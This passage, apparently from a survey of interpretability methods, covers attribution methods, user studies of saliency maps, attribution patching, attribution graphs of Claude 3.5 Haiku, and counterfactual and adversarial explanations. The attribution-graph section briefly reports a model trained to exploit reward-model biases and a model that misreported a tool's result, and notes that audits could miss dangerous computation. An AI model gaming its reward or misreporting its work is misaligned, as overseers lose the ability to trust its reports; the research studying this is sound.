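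The theorem requires features that can vary continuously, a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to include those constructed in its proof. Neural networks normally meet the last condition, whereas for linear models most attribution methods give the right answer. The plain gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood, but it too can fail for larger changes.

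Models like Q are a worst case that training may rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the output and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about maps that people read region by region.

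The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use extra knowledge about the data or the training. Attributions can also still be used for their original purpose, dividing up the difference from a baseline. Someone who wants to know how a higher income would change a prediction can run the model with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if a network's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether the output depends on a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a dependence.

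### Whether maps help people

An imperfect map might still be useful. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. The maps improved people's performance in some studies, had no effect in many, and made it worse in some. In tasks that involved understanding the network, such as predicting its answers or detecting its biases, maps usually helped only where the network was wrong, whereas in tasks that involved judging the image with the network's help, maps usually helped only where it was right. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference, and scores on automatic tests of faithfulness typically did not match how much the maps helped people.

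In the Grad-CAM study, one of the positive results, untrained people used the maps to recognise the stronger of two networks. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine-learning experience a similar task. Both networks were supposed to detect trains and buses, but the researchers had deliberately trained one on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and lorries. Participants studied 32 examples, then chose which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images. In a separate task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer.

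Some participants saw maps only with the examples and others saw them throughout. Im and colleagues also tested an "oracle", an artificial map whose highlighting followed simple rules designed to reveal the right answer.

| Maps | Choosing the network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
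| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the first row was statistically significant. The study was small, with margins of error of about 9 to 12 percentage points, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. If people gain little even from the oracle's map, which practically contains the answer, they may fail with a real map because it is hard to read, not because it is unfaithful.

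The maps did affect what people noticed. When asked to describe the networks, 41.7% of those with the oracle mentioned the false alarms about cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blurring task, 83.3% of the people without maps noticed that blurring never changed a negative answer, but only 12.5% of those with real maps did. Some of those with real maps who missed this found intricate patterns in the maps instead, such as a supposed difficulty with vehicles at certain angles.

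Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of model predictions on text and tabular data with 32 students. The students predicted a model's answers before and after seeing explanations of other examples, so the explanations could not reveal the answers. With LIME, their accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, for a model that predicted people's incomes from a table. For film reviews it rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The income result is encouraging but not conclusive. The study made ten comparisons, covering five methods on two kinds of data, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong in about one in eight such studies. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but these ratings did not predict which explanations helped them anticipate its answers to altered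 inputs.

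## Tracing one decision to weights and internal components

A saliency map shows the gradient for each input. To compute it, a program works backwards through the network from the output, obtaining the gradient for every activation and weight along the way. Training uses the weight gradients to adjust the weights. In a trained model, the same gradients indicate which parts of the network contributed to a particular decision.

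### The weights behind a refusal

In the imaginary credit model, applicant B has h1 = 0.6 and h2 = 0.3, so the score is 1 − 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.5. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives its contribution to this score:

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in the score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 to score | −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| h2 to score | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Income to h1 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
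| Savings to h1 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Constant in h1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Debt to h2 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Constant in h2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The top three contributions add up to the score. Most of the refusal comes from the −1.2 for the output weight on h1, which the next three rows break down. The constant in h1, also called its *bias*, lowers B's score by 2 points because it sets the total that income and savings have to reach. B's income and savings each add back 0.4. The last two rows likewise add up to the −0.3 for h2.

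A contribution of −1.2 means that setting the weight to zero should raise the score by about 1.2. This is exact for the output weight on h1, and without that weight B would score 0.7 and get the loan. Removing the bias would also raise the score by 1.2, not by the 2 its contribution implies, because h1 would drop to zero and ReLU stops it from going any lower. For applicant A, h1 is already zero, so every weight on the route through h1 has a contribution of zero. The same saturation affects input gradients.

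The credit model has eight weights, but a language model with 8 billion would produce 8 billion contributions for every token it writes. Most would be tiny, but together they could add up to more than the largest few. Even a large contribution would be hard to interpret, because a single weight often reads from or writes to a coordinate of the residual stream that has no meaning of its own. Parameter decomposition addresses this by grouping the weights into parts. More often, researchers score activations, such as the output of an attention head, a neuron or a feature, because each combines the effects of many weights.

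### Estimating the effect of a swap

Activation patching, which Li and colleagues used to train their explainers, measures a component's effect directly by replacing its activation with the one from a second prompt. The two prompts might be "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". Each component needs its own run of the model, and there can be billions of components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model.

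*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects at once:

estimated effect = (**h′** − **h**) · ∂L/∂**h**

Here **h** is a component's activation on the original prompt, **h′** is its activation on the second prompt, and L is a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of two answers. Computing all the activations and gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

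The formula assumes that the output changes linearly between **h** and **h′**. In the credit model, the input to h1's ReLU is z = 1 − a − b, which is −1 for applicant A and 0.6 for applicant B.

| Swap | Estimated effect on the score | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| A's h1 into B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A's z into B | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| B's z into A | 0 | −1.2 |

The estimate of 0 is the most harmful of these errors because researchers would never check a component with that estimate. They usually use real patching to check the components with the largest estimates, so they would soon discover that 3.2 was too high.

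Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses. One is saturation in attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its query or key barely changes its attention, but a full swap might redirect it. They therefore recalculate the attention weights exactly after the swap and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two forward runs.

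The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimated effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disturbs the cancellation, and average the absolute sizes of the estimates. This takes up to one extra backward pass per layer.

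They called the method with both corrections AtP∗ and judged it by how many runs it took to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and the corrections improved it further. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. They also patched random groups of the remaining components to set a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

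### Better estimates

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient in the formula with the coefficients that layer-wise relevance propagation passes backwards. This takes no more passes than attribution patching. They compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object. The correlations with the true effects were:

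| Model | Component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Small | Attention | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Small | MLP | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | MLP | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | Residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2-7B | MLP | 0.471 | 0.622 |

For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, ordinary attribution patching was useless and RelP was nearly perfect. But RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, so it is doubtful how well it would work on models many times that size. The test prompts also came from only three sentence templates.

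Another approach keeps the gradient and estimates its error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected effect = **g** · **δ** + ½ **δ**ᵀ**Hδ**

where **δ** is the change in the activation, **g** the gradient and **H** the table of second derivatives. The term takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass. If it is large compared with the original estimate, that estimate is unreliable, so researchers can limit the correction to the doubtful components.

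Zhang and Wang found that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component, not in the component's own nonlinear function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the component's own curvature gave worse estimates than making no correction. Dividing the swap into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

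The latest improvement, from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses real patching to measure a small sample of components exactly, then shifts the estimates for all the others by the sample's median error. This helps because the errors of most components tend to have the same sign on a single prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same amount of computation to check the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Correcting for each component's typical error, learned from a few prompts, reduced the error in its average effect on factual questions by 75–79%. The researchers caution that accurate effects for single components do not guarantee that a circuit built from those components will reproduce the behaviour.

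### Neurons that store facts

Integrated gradients can also be applied to an activation inside the network, which avoids saturation at the price of more computation. Moving applicant A's z from −1 to 0.6 in small steps and adding up the gradients gives the correct effect of −1.2. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) uses this approach to look for MLP neurons that store particular facts. The model has to fill in a missing word, and a neuron's score is

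attribution = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where w̄ is the neuron's actual activation and P is the probability of the correct word. The integral follows this probability as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Neurons that score above a threshold are candidates for "knowledge neurons". *Truth Neurons* (2025) extends the search to attention layers and looks for neurons involved in telling true statements from false ones.

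Researchers disagree about whether editing such neurons changes the fact. If silencing a few neurons makes "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", some conclude that those neurons store the fact. Critics reply that the edit may change only which word follows certain phrases. The attribution cannot show which view is right, because it measures only the probability of one word in one prompt. A better test is to edit the neurons and then ask questions that depend on the fact without repeating the phrase, such as which country a visitor to the Eiffel Tower is in or where the French president's office is. Huang and colleagues also found that changing a single neuron was never enough, which is another reason for caution.

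### Building an attribution graph

A list of important components does not show how they work together. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for drawing the intermediate steps behind one output as a network called an *attribution graph*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

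The MLP layers are the main obstacle, because their neurons have mixed meanings and their nonlinear functions complicate the gradients. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced these layers with a trained *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, but it predicts the MLP layers' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

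A model that runs on these features instead of its own MLPs is called a *replacement model*, and it is only an approximation. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the prompts, which excluded very easy ones. For each prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore make three adjustments:

- They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, as a fixed *error term*.
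- They freeze the attention patterns at the values from the original run.
- They freeze the divisors in the normalisation layers in the same way.

The output now matches the original exactly, though only because the error terms make up for whatever the features miss.

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

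A(s→t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ is the gradient of the target's total input with respect to that activation. The gradient comes from a backward pass through a *Jacobian*, a table of gradients of several outputs with respect to several inputs. In this case it relates the residual stream at a later point to the residual stream at an earlier one. With the attention patterns and divisors frozen, the direct connections between features are linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its total input. For applicant B, the edges into h1 would be −0.2 from income, −0.2 from savings and 1 from the constant, which makes 0.6. The edge from h1 to the score would be −1.2, the same as the contribution of the output weight.

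Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the least important parts. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply these shares along each path to the output. If **A** is the table of scaled edges, the total influence over paths of every length is

**B** = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + …

Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller while losing about 20% of the explanation. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand, which takes a trained person an hour or two.

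### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might first have identified the state. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features that promote the name of a capital, activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, so the model appears to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

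The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the route in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the capital features, and the model named a different state's capital. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give an answer that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a version of the prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

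The swap is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, since the prompt did not change. The evidence about the rest of the graph is weaker. Researchers usually push features to a negative multiple of their original activation instead of switching them off, and Ameisen and colleagues typically chose the range of layers where this had the largest effect. These experiments therefore confirm the direction of an effect better than its size.

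A graph can correctly outline how a model solves an addition problem but leave the details unexplained. For 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit on one route and the approximate size of the sum on another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

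Graphs can also distinguish between different reasons for the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, like the one in the NLA auditing game, and asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup. It answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model bias contributed only weakly, while general cooking features, such as those for herbs, had stronger direct connections to "chocolate". Training had apparently given the model a habit of mentioning chocolate in any recipe, alongside the broader motive of exploiting reward-model biases. That motive still affected the answer, which changed to "vegetables" when the researchers suppressed its features. Anthropic later used a graph similarly to support its account of why Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result.

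### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Freezing attention leaves out why a head attends to some tokens and not others. For example, Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature for the letter "B" in the list of options, but it omits how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct, because the model does this through attention.

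Error terms can also cut an explanation short, because they influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path cannot be traced back beyond them. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not find out what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because something has switched off the features that would have made it decline.

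To measure faithfulness more generally, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. The graphs are therefore most reliable for effects that span few layers.

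A graph may also describe a different method from the one the model uses. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by five organisations, discusses evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain many features for particular combinations of digits, like entries in a lookup table. The transcoder preserves the information but breaks up the helix. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

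In safety audits, these gaps matter most when a graph shows nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one is only slight evidence that a model is safe.

### Replications and extensions

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of openly available models, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. People had generated over 7,000 graphs there by August 2025. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) describes an update that lets users steer the features in a graph, so they can run tests like the Texas swap themselves. EleutherAI released its own software. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a circuit in GPT-2 that earlier research had described.

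According to the joint review, these replications reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in small models and for simpler behaviour than in Haiku. The groups also compared transcoders. One measure was the *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the input tokens without passing through an error term. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than simpler single-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the single-layer one scored 0.37.

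Part of the advantage comes from shorter paths. When many layers in a row repeat the same feature, such as one for Copenhagen, a cross-layer transcoder can merge the copies into one. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the model actually builds up the idea of Copenhagen over many layers, the graph hides this. Training a transcoder to match the model's output more closely does not necessarily help either. When the groups did this with a GPT-2 transcoder, its predictions moved closer to the original's, but its replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

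*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the largest gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and adding this information to the graphs. Neuronpedia (2026) has since added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also covers attention.

Other methods trace circuits without a replacement model. Arora and colleagues' gradient-based method uses the model's own MLP neurons, which avoids the error terms that a transcoder introduces. Whether circuits of neurons are larger than circuits of features may depend on the model and the method. Arora and colleagues needed about as many neurons as features in Llama 3.1 8B. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, however, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, while about 1,500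 neurons accounted for only half.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator. In the image generator, transcoders reproduced the MLP layers about as accurately as, or more accurately than, sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale.

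Interpreting the graphs still takes a lot of human work. A forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes a way to group features automatically by how they respond to related prompts. The simplified versions of two graphs about capital cities had an average replacement score of 0.53, so almost half of the influence on the answer still could not be traced back to the prompt.

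## The smallest input change that alters a decision

An attribution graph describes how a model reached a decision, but a refused loan applicant may care more about what would have changed it. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that everyday explanations are contrastive, because people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A *counterfactual explanation* meets this need by giving a nearby input for which the model would have decided differently. An example is "You were refused with an income of 0.2, but an income of 0.46 would have got you the loan."

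Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people subject to automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. These explanations don't require the applicant to understand the model or the bank to reveal how it works.

### Searching for the nearest input

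As in feature visualisation, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. If **x** is the original input, **x′** the altered one and y′ the desired output, they look for the **x′** that minimises

λ · (f(**x′**) − y′)² + d(**x**, **x′**)

The first term is large when the output misses the target, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The search runs as follows:

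1. Start from a random **x′** and a small λ.
2. Follow the gradient with respect to **x′** downhill until the total stops falling.
3. If the output is still too far from y′, increase λ and continue.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

In the imaginary credit model, applicant B has a score of −0.5 and gradients of 2, 2 and −1 for income, savings and debt. Suppose the target is 0, the edge of approval, and d is the squared straight-line distance. With λ = 1 the search stops at a score of −0.05, and with λ = 10 at about −0.005. As λ grows, the change in B's inputs approaches

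0.5 · (2, 2, −1) / (2² + 2² + 1²) ≈ (0.11, 0.11, −0.06)

B therefore needs about 0.11 more income, 0.11 more savings and 0.06 less debt to bring the score to 0. Any further change in the same direction means approval.

### How the distance decides the advice

If d is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest solutions add 0.25 to income, add 0.25 to savings, or split 0.25 between them in any proportion. The three-part change is farther by this measure, with a total of 0.28. Its straight-line distance is shorter, at 0.17 compared with 0.25 for changing income alone.

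Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum of absolute changes because it tends to alter only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much people typically differ on it. If debts vary ten times as much as incomes and savings among the bank's applicants, the nearest solution for B is to cut debt by 0.3, to the point where it stops affecting the score, and to add 0.1 to income or savings. Most of the advice now concerns debt, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

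The researchers found similar differences with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For one student with a below-average prediction, they asked what would have made it average:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
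| Absolute changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Plain squared distance counts a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point, so the search produced an impossible grade average. It also gave students a race of 0.3 or −1.0, although the data allowed only 0 (white) and 1 (black). The researchers then ran the search once for each permitted value and kept the result closer to the original input.

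In Wachter and colleagues' examples, the nearest solution for both black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The solutions for the white students, from the same network, left race unchanged. The researchers therefore warn that such a counterfactual is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

### Why the search fails on images

On photographs, the same search usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks identical to the original but gets a different label. Wachter and colleagues describe adversarial examples as counterfactuals under another name. Adversarial examples arise because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a photograph has 150,000 pixel values, and changing any one of them by a thousandth moves the score by 0.00001. Changing all of them by that amount, each in the right direction, moves the score by 1.5,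 though nobody could see the difference.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why counterfactual explanations seem to explain a decision and adversarial examples don't, even though the two procedures are formally equivalent. They answer that an explanation has to change something meaningful to people, such as income, rather than a faint pattern of pixels. Freiesleben (2020), however, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, sees two formal differences, in how close the new input must be to the original and in how it relates to the true label. An adversarial example has to fool the model, whereas approving an applicant with a higher income may be correct. The overlap extends beyond images. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify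 conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

### Making the changes visible

One remedy is to explain only networks trained to resist adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) shows that the search on an ordinary network quickly reaches very high confidence but adds only fine-grained noise, whereas on a robust network it adds features of the target class to the picture. According to the paper, robustness is necessary for visual counterfactuals made directly from pixels.

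A generative model can also help keep the search close to realistic images. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME introduced diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, to this task and used the classifier's gradients to steer each step towards the target class. This takes a lot of computation. A later method, ACE, starts with an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the resulting change more meaningful.

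*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) compares methods that alter photographs of faces to change a classifier's prediction of age. DiME changed the prediction in 94.55% of cases. The Fréchet inception distance measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better. DiME scored 17.8, while two other generative methods, STEEX and DiVE, scored 26.8 and 107.5.

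Even with a diffusion model, an ordinary classifier's gradients may be too noisy. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) therefore uses a second, robust network to correct them. Its pictures were more realistic than those of two earlier methods, and participants in a user study found their features more meaningful. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) tested the idea on eye scans by altering images of healthy eyes to look diseased. An ordinary classifier's gradients added barely visible lesions, while corrected gradients added realistic ones.

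The picture may then reflect the robust helper network rather than the classifier being explained. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tried the method on a classifier with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with saliency maps. The classifier's gradients were meaningless, but the helper network still supplied meaningful directions. A realistic lesion in the picture is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on lesions.

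*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes a partial check, which is to train a copy of the classifier from different starting weights and count how many of the successful counterfactuals also change the copy's decision. A pattern that exploits one network's particular weights should usually fail on the copy. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) counts these successes as a share of all the images attempted, so a method that succeeds only on a few easy images scores low. It also calls for several different counterfactuals per image, because a decision often depends on more than one feature.

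### Changes that a person can make

A realistic change may still be useless to someone who cannot make it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proposes a *flipset*, a list of exact changes, each of which would reverse a decision. Lenders could include it in the notice that US law requires them to send when they refuse credit. The paper also warns that even a simple linear model can leave some people with no way to get approved. B would be in this position if debt were the only thing B could change, since paying it all off would raise the score to just −0.2.

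*Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) formally states the usual limits on how features may change. Some must stay fixed, and others, such as age, may move in only one direction. Within those limits, the method favours a small total change to few features. The limits can increase the smallest change that alters the decision. If B's income is fixed and B can save at most 0.15 more, B must also pay off 0.2 of the debt, a total change of 0.35 instead of 0.25.

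*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that these limits should depend on the person. If a bank assumes that everyone can raise their income, its advice may make an obstacle in someone's circumstances look like a personal failing.

Developers can also build such limits into the model. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen (2026) generate counterfactuals during training and adjust the model until the counterfactuals are plausible and stay within the limits. They report that this also makes the model more resistant to adversarial examples.

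### Editing text

Text has no tiny changes, so a search has to swap whole characters or words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to rank all the possible swaps with a single gradient calculation. If J is the classifier's error, the estimated effect of replacing character a with character b at some position is

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a is 1 if the position contains a and 0 if it doesn't. To combine several swaps, the method keeps the most promising versions of the text and looks for the next swap in each.

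On a character-based news classifier, HotFlip needed to change 4.18% of the characters on average to alter the decision. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto turned a 57% prediction of "World" into a 95% prediction of "Sci/Tech". People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original texts to 85.71% on the altered ones, so these are adversarial examples and not useful explanations. The attack was much weaker on a classifier that read whole words, succeeding on only 2% of the sentences when each replacement word had to have a similar meaning.

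Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, wanted edits that do change the meaning. They first trained an editor, a language model that fills gaps in a text to suit a given label. The method then works like this:

1. Use the gradient to find the words that matter most to the classifier, and blank out some of them.
2. Give the editor the remaining text and the desired label, and have it write 15 versions.
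3. Adjust the share of blanked words, between 0% and 55%, to find the smallest share that changes the decision.
4. If nothing works, continue from the three best versions, for up to three rounds.

| Task | Decisions changed | Words edited |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 91.5% | 33.1% |

When the researchers chose the blanks at random during the editor's training, the edits to film reviews grew to 25.7% of the words, so using gradients to choose the blanks did help keep edits small. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, people changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. People were changing what the review meant, while MiCE was changing what the classifier decided, so the low overlap is not a flaw in MiCE's explanations.

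Changing "7/10" to "4/10" in one glowing review was enough to make the classifier call it negative. Ross and colleagues found that MiCE's smallest edits replaced numerical ratings unusually often. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the rating and could ignore the rest of the review. MiCE took about 15 seconds per review to find an edit.

Current methods ask a large language model to write the edit. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, check each edit on the classifier and, if it fails, return it with feedback for another attempt. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, attributions for the words, or the language model's own criticism. With Llama 3.3 70B as the writer, its own criticism as the feedback and BERT as the classifier, they found:

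| Text edited | Decisions changed, one attempt | Decisions changed, with feedback | Similarity to the original, one attempt | Similarity, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News articles | 41.6% | 90.0% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| First sentence of a pair | 40.2% | 56.6% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Second sentence of a pair | 53.4% | 68.0% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

On news articles, the higher success rate came with much larger edits. A text that has changed that much is little help in locating the classifier's decision boundary. *Macro* (2026) trains the model that writes the edits to balance success rate against edit size, by ranking its edits on whether they change the decision, how much they change it, and how few words they alter.

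### Models that edit their own inputs

A language model can also write counterfactuals for its own decisions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on decisions about income, house prices and heart disease. The inputs had only two to four features, so the researchers could record a model's decision for every possible combination of values and find the true nearest counterfactual.

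When asked what would change its decision, OpenAI's o3 always gave an answer that worked, but the changes were larger than necessary by 16%, 42% and 50% of the data's full range on the three tasks. To get a house classified as worth over $1.5 million, it chose the maximum for every feature in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually suggested one too small to alter the decision. On the income task, the average share of answers that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

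Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these failures, since o3 scored 100% on a test of comparing distances. Randomness doesn't explain them either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91.4% of the failed answers still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. In 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own decision. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

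Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got better results on film reviews and sentence pairs in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, the share of edits that changed the model's own decision ranged from 3% to nearly 97%, and each doubling of model size added about 12 percentage points. Text may be easier because replacing "dull" with "engaging" takes a review well past the decision boundary, whereas finding the smallest change to an income requires knowing exactly where the boundary is. Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how much of the text an edit preserved, but could not determine whether a smaller edit would have worked.

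In another version of the experiment, the model listed the decisive words before editing them. For Qwen2.5-72B on film reviews, this made the edits smaller and the explanations more plausible, as the edits moved closer to the words that people had marked as evidence. However, the explanations became less faithful, with the success rate falling from 94.0% to 82.9%.

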